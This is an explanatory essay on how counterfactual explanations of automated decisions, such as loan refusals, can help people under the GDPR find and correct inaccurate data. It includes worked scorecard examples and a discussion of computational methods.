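# Counterfactual explanations and the correction of inaccurate data behind automated decisions

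## What can a person do when an automated decision may rest on wrong data?

A counterfactual explanation states that a decision about a person would have been different if certain data behind it had been different, as in "We would have granted the loan if your file had shown no missed payment." The idea comes from the study of automated decisions, which a computer system makes about people with no meaningful human involvement. Such systems, and others that leave humans some role, help decide who gets credit, a university place, a social benefit or a shift at work. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) draws on more than 70 European court rulings, regulators' decisions and pieces of guidance about such systems. A counterfactual explanation can help a person understand a result or plan for a better one. Proponents argue that it also helps people find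 out that a system used wrong data and have the data corrected.

A bank might refuse a woman a loan and tell her so in a two-line letter. The bank holds several thousand items of data about her, and one of them falsely records that she missed a payment three years ago, when in fact she paid on time. She doesn't know that the entry exists, whether the system used it, or whether she would have got the loan if it had been correct.

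The record is everything the bank holds about her, and an input is any item in the record that the system used in the decision. Some inputs are facts that somebody supplied or observed, such as a salary or a payment date. Others are inferred data, which the bank or another organisation derives about her, such as a guess at her spending habits. A score is an inferred number, often an estimate of how likely she is to fall behind on repayments.

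A score produced by one system can be an input to another. Suppose a credit agency computes a person's score from a payment history that contains a false entry, and a bank's system uses only the score. The false entry is not among the bank's inputs, so she could check all of them and find only a low score, which does not look like a mistake.

### The rights in outline

Her rights come from the European Union's (2016) General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, and she is the data subject, the person the data are about.

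The controller is primarily responsible for accuracy. Article 5(1)(d), as reproduced by the Carter Center, an American non-profit organisation, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and requires the controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Whether data count as inaccurate depends partly on the purpose of the processing. An old address may be harmless in an archive of past customers but do a good deal of harm in a system that scores people by neighbourhood. The duty applies even if nobody complains, but a bank presumably believes its own entry, and the customer is the one who knows it is wrong.

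Article 15 gives her the right to access her data. The bank must confirm whether it processes data about her and, if so, give her a copy. It must also tell her its purposes, the recipients of the data and, for anything it did not collect from her, whatever it knows about the source. If it makes automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 covers, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026), an article on planned changes to the GDPR, mentions Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

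Article 16, the right to rectification, requires the bank to correct inaccurate data about her without undue delay and to complete incomplete data where the purpose of the processing calls for it. Under Article 18, she can demand that the bank stop using a disputed entry for most purposes while it checks the entry. After making a correction, the bank must inform everyone it disclosed the data to under Article 19, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the bank refuses to correct the data, she can complain free of charge to the national data protection authority, which can order the correction.

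The right to contest the decision itself is narrower. It comes from Article 22, which applies only to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on her. The word "solely" excludes many decisions. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national regulators, treats a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved, so Article 22 still applies when an employee merely rubber-stamps the result. But Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna report that in a number of disputes, courts found that some human involvement, often limited, was enough to make the article inapplicable.

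Where Article 22 applies, the controller may decide in this way only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the ground is contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human step in, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain its own safeguards.

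A refused borrower may lose the right to contest the decision under Article 22(3) of the GDPR if a clerk genuinely reviewed her application. She keeps the rights to access and correct her personal data under Articles 15 and 16, which apply whether or not the decision was fully automated. However, Article 23 lets EU or national law restrict these rights for purposes that include policing and the execution of criminal penalties. A prisoner denied parole because of an automated risk score may therefore have weaker rights than the borrower.

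These articles may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The governments of the member states agreed their position on it on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The EU institutions will negotiate next, White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the 2016 text still applies. Turki writes that researchers for the European Trade Union Institute expect the Commission's version to weaken employees' data rights.

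### Finding, showing, correcting

The refused borrower wants a new decision based on correct data. To get one, she has to find the error and show that it was decisive, meaning that the system would have granted the loan without it. She also has to get the bank to correct the entry and then decide again.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. The applicant may get the bank to correct a misspelt street name, but the refusal will stand because the system never used the street. She may find a false missed payment that the system did use, but her income may be so low that it would have refused her anyway. She may prove that the entry was decisive and get it corrected, but the bank may only invite her to apply again next year. Or she may know that the missed payment caused the refusal but have no document to prove that she paid.

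The GDPR does not help equally with everything on this list. Article 15 helps her find errors, Article 16 helps her correct them, and Article 22(3), where it applies, lets her contest the decision. No such provision helps her show that an error affected the decision. Article 16 applies whether or not it did, which helps a person who only wants accurate data, but also lets the bank correct the entry without ever revealing whether it led to the loan refusal.

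### The argument for a short list

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, begin their argument for counterfactual explanations with a reading of the GDPR. In their view, its binding text contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision, and the phrase appears only in Recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble. They read Articles 13 to 15 as requiring controllers to disclose an overview for a general audience, covering what categories of data the system uses, why they are relevant, and how a low credit rating might affect someone's payment options.

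Opponents of this reading at the time included the German commentator von Lewinski, who held that a person could use Article 15 after a decision to learn its main reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since read Article 15 more generously than Wachter and colleagues did. But Wachter and colleagues had textual evidence for their reading. The duty to inform people about automated decisions refers to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3, which contains the right to contest, whereas an earlier draft referred to all of Article 22. They inferred that the legislators deliberately left out information useful for contesting decisions.

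They argue that the right to rectification has the same gap. A person may have inaccurate data corrected, but the controller need not tell her which records most influenced the decision. If it holds a lot of data about her and she doesn't know which of it was relevant, she "may have to check tens of thousands of items for inaccuracies".

A counterfactual explanation would make wrong data easier to find because it briefly shows which data the decision depended on. In one example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if her income had been £45,000. She now has one item to check. If the income on file is wrong or incomplete, she has a ground for contesting the refusal without having to learn how the system works inside. The lender's software finds such explanations by searching for small changes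 to the inputs that alter the result.

There is more in this than a saving of time. Write *f* for the system, *x* for the inputs as the bank recorded them and *x′* for the same inputs with only the income changed to £45,000. The explanation amounts to two facts: *f(x)* is a refusal and *f(x′)* is an offer. If the applicant really earns £45,000 and the other inputs are correct, then *x′* is simply the truth about her. She has found the error and shown that it was decisive in a single step, and what remains is to get the income corrected and the decision made again. (If she earns £50,000 the inference is a little weaker, since nothing in the explanation guarantees that the system treats £50,000 at least as well as £45,000, though one would expect a sensible credit model to do so.)

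Proponents argue that the proposal also places little burden on controllers. A counterfactual explanation reveals far less about the system than full disclosure would, which protects trade secrets and the privacy of other people in the data, and software can compute it automatically. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues want controllers to give such explanations "unconditionally" to anyone who asks, whatever the outcome and whether or not a human took part in the decision. They prefer a varied set of counterfactuals to a single one, and note that a controller must either compute the set when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model as it was at the time.

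Counterfactual explanations do not provide the statistical evidence needed to test a system for bias, and they may not be enough when people need to understand how the whole system works. Their value for contesting a decision depends on what happens after the challenge. If a human makes a new decision and disregards the algorithm's output entirely, an explanation of the old result has no practical effect on the new one. An explanation helps when the system runs again, or when a human considers its output, because it can draw attention to an inaccurate input.

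*Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box* appeared in its journal version on 10 May 2018, according to Oxford's repository entry. Its passages on Article 16 have the same wording in an earlier draft and in the March 2018 text, which dates from after the journal accepted the article. A neighbouring passage changed in the later text to say that the human who monitors a renewed automated decision may rely on the affected person's own objections, which brings the procedure closer to a check on disputed data.

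### How heavy is the burden?

The phrase "tens of thousands of items" has no footnote in either version, so it is an illustration, not a measurement. Still, checking even 10,000 items at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours.

| Items to check | At 10 seconds each | At 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 167 hours |
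| 30,000 | 83 hours | 500 hours |

A person can recognise their own date of birth in ten seconds, but checking whether a payment left their account on the third of the month or the fifth takes longer, because they have to find an old statement. The right-hand column may therefore be closer to the truth for financial data. Few people would spend 28 hours on a refused loan, let alone 167.

If a lender holds only a 40-field application form, the applicant can check it in a few minutes, or in 40 minutes if every field needs a document, so a counterfactual explanation saves her very little time. The argument of Wachter and colleagues is strongest for controllers with large records, such as a bank with years of card transactions or a platform that logs every trip a driver makes.

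Suppose a bank holds 10,000 items of data about a borrower, its system used 40 of them, and she needs 10 seconds to check each one. Checking all 10,000 would take her 28 hours. If the bank listed the 40 inputs with their recorded values, she could check them in seven minutes. A counterfactual explanation that named two of the 40 would cut that to 20 seconds. Nearly all of the saving comes from learning which items were inputs, and the bank could disclose that without computing a counterfactual. But if the system used 5,000 inputs, checking the full list would still take 14 hours, so a way to pick out the few that mattered would be much more useful.

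The 20-second figure also depends on the false item being one of the two that the explanation names. If the explanation names the borrower's income and length of employment, and both are correct, she will find nothing wrong. She may well conclude that all her data are correct, and the false missed payment will remain on her record.

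## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how is it computed?

The inputs an explanation names depend on how the lender's software searches for it. Wachter and colleagues give every explanation the same form: the system returned score *p* because certain inputs had certain values, and it would have returned a different score, *p′*, if those inputs had had other values and "all other variables had remained constant". In their loan example, only income changes, from £30,000 to £45,000.

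Many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal. If £45,000 would have been enough, then £60,000 probably would have been too, and so might £45,000 with a different postcode. An ideal counterfactual, on this account, therefore changes the values as little as possible. The idea comes from philosophy, where David Lewis analysed "if A had happened, B would have happened" by asking what holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. Philosophers have never agreed on how to measure that similarity, but computing a counterfactual requires a numerical measure, so somebody has to choose one.

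### A loan, worked through

Banks that lend to consumers mostly use scorecards, short tables of points that regulators can inspect, according to Navas-Palencia (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling*. Suppose a lender scores its applicants like this and approves anyone with at least 540 points:

points = 468 + 4 per €1,000 of income − 40 per missed payment + 6 per year at the current address − 10 per recent credit application − 2 per €1,000 of debt

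The lender has recorded that an applicant earns €30,000, has missed one payment, has lived at her address for two years, has applied for credit three times and owes €6,000. Her score is 468 + 120 − 40 + 12 − 30 − 12 = 518, which is 22 points too low, so the system refuses her.

We can change one input at a time and leave the others as recorded. Income brings 4 points per €1,000, so she would need another €5,500, or €35,500 in all. Without the missed payment she would have 558 points, which is more than enough. Each whole year at her address adds 6 points, so she would need six years there instead of two, which gives 542. Removing two of the credit applications would add only 20 points, so all three would have to be removed, which gives 548. Changing her debt alone would not be enough, because even with no debt she would reach only 530.

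So there are four counterfactuals that change a single input, and none of them changes debt. Her debt still lowered her score by 12 points, and changing it together with another input can change the decision. If she owed nothing, an income of €32,500 would be enough.

(Real scorecards usually group values into bands. In an example from Navas-Palencia, an outside risk estimate below 59.5 earns 5.43 points and one of 65.5 or more earns 25.44. With bands, the explanation would name the edge of a band, but the reasoning is the same.)

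### Which change is the smallest?

To pick the closest of the four, the lender must compare €5,500 with four years and with one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues do this by dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how much that input varies between people. It is the median of people's distances from the input's median. If five people have made 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6 credit applications, the median is 3, the distances from it are 3, 2, 0, 2 and 3, and the median of those distances is 2. It would still be 2 if the last person had made 60 applications. This resistance to extreme values is one reason to prefer the measure to the more common standard deviation.

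The distance between the recorded inputs *x* and a changed version *x′* is then the sum over all inputs *k*:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ stands for the median absolute deviation of input *k*. The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Input | Recorded | Value that would bring approval | Points then | Median absolute deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €35,500 | 540 | €10,000 | 0.55 |
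| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 558 | 1 | 1 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | 542 | 4 | 1 |
| Credit applications | 3 | 0 | 548 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Debt | €6,000 | none | 530 at most | €5,000 | none |

Income is the closest, so the lender would write: "If your income had been €35,500, we would have granted the loan."

No mixture of changes gains the missing 22 points over a shorter distance than raising her income alone. That adds 40 points per unit of distance. Reducing missed payments adds points at the same rate, but she can only remove a whole one, which is a full unit of distance. Changing the address adds 24 points per unit, applications 20 and debt 10. Since no input adds more than 40, gaining 22 points takes a distance of at least 22/40 = 0.55. When distance is a plain sum like this, the shortest route usually changes only the input with the best rate, so the explanation is short.

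If the lender instead squared each scaled change before adding, one large change would count for more than several small ones, and the search would spread the 22 points over all the inputs. The closest counterfactual for this applicant would then be an income of €32,058, 0.79 missed payments, about two and a half years at the address, 2.79 credit applications and a debt of €5,743. The calculation is correct, but nobody could check a file against figures such as 0.79 missed payments.

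Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a small neural network they had trained to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they searched for the smallest changes that would produce exactly the average prediction. When they measured distance by plain squared differences, the search gave race, recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black, values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students whose real averages were between 2.4 and 3.7. When they used the sum of scaled changes instead, the grade averages did not change. The first student's counterfactual changed only the exam score, from 39.0 to 34.0. For the two black students, the closest counterfactual changed race as well as the exam score, which was evidence that the network's prediction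 depended on race.

A second test used an eight-input database on diabetes among women of Pima heritage and looked for changes that would bring a woman's risk score to 0.5. In the published examples, changing only the insulin level was enough for two of the three women. The third also needed a change in blood glucose.

Russell (2019) pointed out in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* that the median absolute deviation is zero for any yes/no input, which would make the formula divide by zero. Russell, who also co-wrote the 2017 proposal, substitutes a scaled standard deviation for such inputs. Missed payments would probably need the same substitution in practice, since most borrowers have none.

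The ranking also depends on whose data the deviations come from. Among applicants with more similar incomes, the deviation might be €5,000 instead of €10,000. The same €5,500 difference in income would then be 1.1 units, and the missed payment and the address would both be closer. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that users of the method overlook several assumptions, including that a lender can put euros, years and payments on one scale just by looking at how they vary in its own data.

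### How the software finds it

With five inputs one can find the answer by hand. For a neural network with thousands of weights, Wachter and colleagues set up a search with this objective:

arg minₓ′ max_λ  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *f* gives the score, so *f(x)* is 518 for the applicant, and *y′* is the score wanted, 540. The first term grows as the score of the candidate *x′* gets further from the target, and the second grows as *x′* moves away from the recorded inputs. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. Raising λ makes the first term as large as one likes for any candidate that misses the target, which leaves the closest candidate that hits the target as the solution.

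In practice the software works upwards. It fixes a small λ, finds the best candidate, raises λ and starts again, until the score is near enough to the target. Suppose that only income may change in the loan example. At each λ, the search would settle here:

| λ | Income | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | €32,375 | 527.5 |
| 0.01 | €35,188 | 538.75 |
| 0.1 | €35,469 | 539.88 |
| 1 | €35,497 | 539.99 |

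When λ is small, the calculation gives more weight to staying near the recorded income than to reaching 540. As λ grows, the answer approaches €35,500 but never reaches it, so the software has to accept a small tolerance or aim slightly high.

To find the best candidate at each step, the software can use the same algorithms that train the network. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions fit fixed data, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data. Researchers had already used this method to make "adversarial" images, which differ from a real photograph by changes too small to see but get a different label. These images show that a candidate can be very close to the original and still be something that could not occur in the world.

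An exact target score causes problems when inputs can change only in whole steps. Removing the missed payment gives a score of 558, which is 18 points above the target, and the squared term penalizes this as heavily as an 18-point shortfall. With a large λ, the search would reject this candidate even though the lender would have approved it. Russell therefore requires only that the score be on the approval side of the cutoff. He also drops λ, because large values make the search unstable, and uses a solver that handles whole numbers exactly. This works for linear scores, and Navas-Palencia does much the same for scorecards. For neural networks, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, replace the squared term with a penalty that falls to zero once the score is past the cutoff by a margin.

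### More than one answer

A single counterfactual may be based on data that are correct and that the person cannot alter, even though changing other data would also have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues therefore prefer to offer several. They find these by starting the search from different random points, because for a neural network the search can end at different counterfactuals.

That doesn't work for a linear score, such as the one in the loan example. Russell showed that, except when there are ties, the objective has one minimum, and the search reaches it from every starting point. To get varied explanations, he instead forbids the next search from using any change that an explanation has already used. If changes to income are barred, the closest explanations for the loan applicant are all at a distance of 1: no missed payment, six years at the address, or four years at the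 address combined with only two credit applications.

Russell repeated the law-school test with a linear model. Three of the five students got only one explanation, because the search found no others worth listing. The other two, who were white and predicted to do better than average, got three and two explanations. For both of them, one explanation was that the model would have predicted a below-average result if they had been black. In the original test, the closest counterfactuals had changed race only for black students.

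Lists of counterfactual explanations also get long. Russell tried the method on home-equity credit data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The first explanations for a "bad" rating typically changed two or three inputs. Later ones changed more than ten, so he advises shortening the list before a customer sees it. One explanation changed a single input but was hardly more useful, because the customer's accounts would have had to be 352 months old on average instead of 37.

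Mothilal and colleagues search for the whole set together. They add a third term to the objective, which rewards variety. For two counterfactuals the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + *D*)², where *D* is the distance between them, so it is zero if they are identical. With the distances from the loan example, the reward is 0.09 for incomes of €35,500 and €36,000, and 0.85 for an income of €35,500 and a clean payment record. On four datasets, including one from the lending platform LendingClub, nearly all the counterfactuals they generated changed the result, and the sets were more varied than those from simpler methods. However, the counterfactuals were farther from the original inputs, because a varied set has to include changes that are not the smallest.

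### Why the model of the day matters

Every step of the search uses one particular model, *f*, but lenders retrain their models. Suppose the pass mark is 540 when the lender refuses the applicant, and the lender raises it to 550 before computing the explanation. The explanation would then give €38,000 as the income she needed. If her true income is €36,000 and the lender recorded it wrongly, she would conclude that the error made no difference. But €36,000 would have given her 542 points, enough to pass on the day of the decision, so the error did change the outcome.

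Even small changes to a model can invalidate many closest counterfactuals, which lie only just past the decision boundary. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, computed counterfactuals for neural networks and then altered the networks in eight ways, such as retraining on a resampled version of the data or flipping a few labels. Resampling changed only about 5% of the networks' ordinary predictions. But averaged across the eight kinds of change, just 52% of the counterfactuals found by the 2017 method still led to approval on the FICO data, and 59% still led to the desired prediction on the diabetes data.

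Their study is about recourse, advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time, and there the remedy is a safety margin. One method they tested, RobX, kept nearly all of its counterfactuals valid on the FICO data, but at two to three times the distance. Someone who wants to know whether wrong data caused a past refusal needs the exact threshold as it stood on the day of the decision, and a margin can mislead them. If the lender padded its answer to €40,000, an applicant who really earns €36,000 would again think that the error had not mattered.

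### What the statement leaves open

"If your income had been €35,500, we would have granted the loan" describes the lender's system and the inputs it held. It does not mean that a pay rise would get her the loan. Barocas and colleagues give the case of a man who takes a better-paid job to satisfy a lender and so resets his length of employment, which the lender also counts. Similarly, if the applicant moves to another city for a job at €36,000, her years at the address drop to zero and she scores 530. If she stays where she is for two more years, she gains 12 points and needs a rise of only €2,500. Both outcomes are compatible with the explanation, because it holds every other input at its recorded value. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out cause and effect, since a reliable causal model of a person's circumstances is very hard to build.

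The explanation also does not imply that the recorded income is wrong. The search uses only the recorded inputs, the model and the deviations, none of which contains information about whether a recorded value is true. The lender would therefore send the same explanation whether or not the recorded income was correct.

Wachter and colleagues want the explanation to guide a person's check of her data, and they defend their distance as a sensible model of mistakes, in which errors in different inputs are independent and large errors are rarer than small ones. If they are right, and each input's errors are in proportion to its deviation, the closest counterfactual is also the likeliest set of mistakes that would account for the refusal. But the deviations measure how much applicants differ, and a lender's mistakes need not follow that pattern. Whether the explanation identifies the input that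 is in error therefore depends on what kinds of errors the lender's files contain.

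## Does the explanation name the input that is wrong?

Suppose the missed payment on the loan applicant's file belongs to another customer with the same name. She has never missed one, so on correct data she would have scored 558 points and got the loan. But the closest counterfactual is still a higher income, and the lender writes that €35,500 would have been enough. The letter is accurate, but she checks the income on her file, finds the correct figure of €30,000, and concludes that she earns too little, without discovering the error.

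The lender's software could have exposed it. A complete list of single-input counterfactuals would have four entries: an income of at least €35,500, no missed payment, at least six years at the address, or no recent credit applications. She would probably spot the stranger's missed payment at once. If the lender's record on her holds 200 items, she checks 4 of them. (Compared with a plain list of the inputs the saving is a single item, since the system used only five.)

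### Aisha's mortgage

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that a counterfactual explanation may fail to expose the error behind a decision. In their example, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio, the share of her income that goes on debts, is too high. The ratio may be wrong because of a clerk's mistake, a faulty formula or outdated data. If the bank tells her that a ratio below some figure *x* would have brought approval, she can work out her own ratio, and if it is already below *x* she knows that something has gone wrong. But many counterfactuals can be true of one refusal, and the bank might send her one about her savings instead. Because "errors like these tend to be random", Huang and Grote write, there is no way to ensure that she gets the one that exposes the error.

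They think the bank should simply ask Aisha whether its record on her is correct and up to date, and run the application again if it isn't. They believe this guarantees that any error comes to light, but that assumes people notice a false entry when they see one.

They do not set a high bar for an explanation. On their account, information supports a challenge if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it would not overturn the decision. The loan applicant's letter does not meet even that standard, because it is about her income, which is correct, and so gives her no reason to ask for a review.

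Wachter and colleagues concede that a single counterfactual may rest on correct data, so they prefer to offer several. How much this helps depends on which inputs tend to contain errors. If the error is equally likely to be in any of the four inputs that could have changed the result, one explanation names the inaccurate input a quarter of the time, and three explanations that each name a different input include it three quarters of the time.

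Their own model of errors is more favorable to the closest counterfactual, because it makes small errors more common than large ones. I assume that exactly one of the applicant's inputs is wrong, that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and that the chance of an error of at least *d* units falls as e^(−d/s), where *s* is the average size of an error, measured in median absolute deviations. If errors average one deviation, income is the wrong input in about 38% of wrongful refusals. If they average a quarter of a deviation, the figure is about 74%. The closest counterfactual is therefore the best single guess under this model, but it could still be wrong more often than right.

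Huang and Grote give no evidence from lenders' files for their claim that errors are random, and Wachter and colleagues give none for their assumption.

### Why a complete list contains the error

The pattern of errors no longer matters if the lender gives every single-input counterfactual instead of one or a few. Suppose the recorded inputs *x* and the true inputs *t* differ only in input *k*, and the error is decisive, so *f(x)* is a refusal and *f(t)* an approval. Then *t* is a single-input counterfactual, because it changes one input of *x* and gives a different result. The full list must therefore contain *t*, so it names input *k* and includes the true value among those that would have brought approval.

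If Aisha's error is a single wrong input and it caused the refusal, it is on the complete list, however random the error is. This holds for any measure of distance and any kind of model, wherever errors tend to occur. Huang and Grote's objection does hold against any selection from that list, including the closest counterfactual or a varied set of three or four.

The argument works even if other inputs are wrong, because input *k* is on the list whenever correcting it alone would change the decision, with everything else left as recorded. But correcting the other errors as well may reverse the approval. Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's file is false and her debt, recorded as €6,000, is really €20,000. Removing the missed payment brings her to 558 points, and correcting the debt takes her back down to 530. The missed payment was a decisive error in the file as it stood, but the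 lender would still refuse her on the correct data.

The list also has to give every range of values that would change the decision. In the loan example more income always helps, so one threshold is enough. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that more income may not always help, because very high incomes can go with volatile self-employment, which may justify a lower estimate of repayment. Or suppose a lender has a special scheme for people who earn less than €25,000 and otherwise requires €35,500. An applicant earns €24,000, but her file says €32,000. If the list gives only the nearest value, €35,500, she will think the error was in her favour. Only a list with both ranges would show her that her true income is in the range for the special scheme.

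The inputs listed in the explanation are places for the applicant to look for an error. To show that the error was decisive, she also needs the true value and evidence for it. Freiesleben and colleagues set out the conditions in a theorem, which assumes that the model is sound by the lender's own standards. If the applicant can prove what her true inputs are, and the model would decide differently on them, the decision breaks the lender's own rules and she has good grounds to contest it. The lender would gain little by denying the assumption, since it would then have to question the model it relies on.

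It would be more convenient if a lender could name an input and say that any error in its recorded value would make the decision wrong too. An ordinary counterfactual does this for a yes/no input, but not for income, because a true income of €31,000 instead of €30,000 would not change the decision. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no method can give this guarantee in every case, because for some people and some systems there is no group of recorded values for which every possible replacement would change the result. They distinguish five types of counterfactual and find that nearly all existing tools produce the same type, which gives new values for certain inputs and guarantees a different result only if the other inputs stay the same.

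### When two inputs are wrong

Now suppose the applicant's payment record is correct but two other inputs are wrong. Her file says she has lived at her address for two years and owes €6,000, when she has lived there for four years and owes €1,000. Her true score is 518 + 12 + 10 = 540, exactly the pass mark. Neither correction is enough alone, since correcting the address gives 530 and correcting the debt gives 528.

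The proof no longer applies, because the true inputs differ from the recorded ones in two places. The complete list still names the address, because six years there would have been enough. But she may well draw the wrong conclusion from it. Her true figure is only four years, so she could decide that the mistake made no difference and not pursue it. It would be better to print the recorded value in the letter and ask her whether it is right.

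Debt is not on the list, because even with no debt she would have had only 530 points. Adding combinations of inputs would not help either, at least if the lender leaves out needless changes. A set of inputs is a minimal counterfactual set if changing the inputs in it can change the decision and no smaller part of the set would be enough. This applicant has four such sets, each with one member: income, missed payments, years at the address and credit applications. Any combination that includes debt also includes one of these, so it is not minimal.

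Sufficient sets help to explain why debt drops out. A sufficient set is a smallest group of inputs whose recorded values fix the result, whatever the other inputs are. Here there is only one, and it consists of the same four inputs. As long as they keep their recorded values, the lender refuses at any level of debt. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the two kinds of set determine each other, in that every sufficient set shares at least one input with every minimal counterfactual set and contains no input it doesn't need for that. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) concludes from this that an input appears in some set of one kind exactly when it appears in some set of the other. By that test debt is irrelevant to this refusal, although it lowered her score by 12 points and correcting it is half of what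 she needs to get the loan.

If correcting all the wrong inputs would turn the refusal into an approval, the complete list of minimal counterfactual sets still names at least one of them, though perhaps not all. We can show this by starting with the set of all wrong inputs and removing them one at a time, for as long as changes to the remaining ones could still alter the decision. The inputs left are all wrong, and they form a minimal counterfactual set, so the complete list includes them.

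The person can find the remaining errors by repeating the process. Once the lender corrects the address, the applicant has 530 points and needs only 10 more. A new list computed from the corrected file would include all five inputs, and for debt it would give €1,000, which is what she actually owes. Each round reveals at least one more wrong input, as long as the refusal still stands and correcting the remaining errors would reverse it. Somebody with three such errors needs at most three rounds, provided that she recognises every false value and the lender recomputes the list each time. The right to rectification suits this procedure fairly well because it doesn't require her to show that the first correction changes anything.

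This works only if the list includes combinations. If the pass mark were 560, the applicant would be 42 points short. An income of €40,500 or nine years at her address would be enough alone. No other single input could make up the difference, but three pairs could: missed payments with credit applications, missed payments with debt, and credit applications with debt. If the missed payment and one of the three applications belong to somebody else, her true score is 568 and the lender should have approved her. A list of single-input counterfactuals would include only her income and her time at the address, which are both correct, and would miss both errors.

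### How long the list gets

If each entry gives all the values that would have worked, a list of single-input counterfactuals has at most one entry per input. A list that includes combinations of inputs can be far longer. No minimal set of inputs contains another, and the number of sets that can meet this restriction is largest when each set holds half the inputs.

| Inputs | Single-input entries, at most | Pairs of inputs | Minimal counterfactual sets, at most |
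|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 252 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 184,756 |
| 40 | 40 | 780 | 137,846,528,820 |

Huang and Grote describe the same growth when they discuss discrimination. A job applicant might have got an interview as a white man but not as a white woman or a black man, so ruling out discrimination requires testing combinations of inputs, and their number grows exponentially with the number of suspect inputs.

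For data errors, this growth matters less than the last column suggests, because the person checks inputs, and 137 billion sets drawn from 40 inputs still involve only 40 inputs. The lender could list the inputs that appear in at least one set and leave out the sets themselves. The remaining difficulty is computing which inputs those are, and it depends on the model. For a scorecard, finding single-input counterfactuals takes one subtraction and one division per input. For a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes/no questions, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that software can find all the minimal sets quickly when the inputs are also yes/no. Each branch that ends in approval has certain conditions, and the ones the person fails form a candidate set. The software then deletes any candidate that contains another.

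Larger models are harder to analyse. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, trained small neural networks and combinations of many decision trees on 21 public datasets with between 7 and 60 inputs. For the tree models, they tried to list every closest counterfactual, meaning those that changed the fewest inputs, for 3,755 predictions. The software hit its five-minute limit in 428 cases. In the rest, the number of closest counterfactuals ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19. Finding one minimal set of inputs to change was much easier, taking well under a second for the typical prediction with either kind of model.

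In at least half of the predictions, the minimal set they found had one member, so a single-input counterfactual existed, which is encouraging for short lists. On the same predictions, a packaged version of the 2017 method changed a median of 16 inputs for the trees and 15 for the networks, whereas the variety-seeking method of Mothilal and colleagues changed two. Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because the 2017 method minimises distance, not the number of inputs changed. The version they tested also aimed for a predicted probability of 1, when anything past the cutoff would have been enough, and this may explain some of the extra changes. Still, an explanation that changes 15 inputs cannot show that one particular error was decisive.

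Their figures also give a rough idea of how much checking a complete list would save. The typical sufficient set had 8 inputs for the trees and 15 for the networks. Since every input in a sufficient set appears in some minimal counterfactual set, a complete list would name at least that many inputs for half of the people. The datasets had 27 inputs on average. A person might therefore have to check more than half of the inputs with the networks, and a plain list of all the inputs would not be much longer.

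### Blanks, namesakes and ratios

The argument so far has treated an error as a wrong value in one box. Files go wrong in other ways too.

When an input is missing, many systems fill in a guess, so *x* contains a value that nobody recorded. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) gives an example in which the true inputs are (1, 1), but the system sees only the second and guesses 2 for the first. A search that starts from (2, 1) explains a decision about inputs the person doesn't have. Suppose that the lender has no entry for the applicant's years at her address and its software assumes two, when she has lived there for eight. With the right figure she would have scored 554. If she reads her record, she will find a blank but no false entry. The complete list is more helpful because it includes the fact that six years would have been enough, but only if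 the lender adds that the system assumed two.

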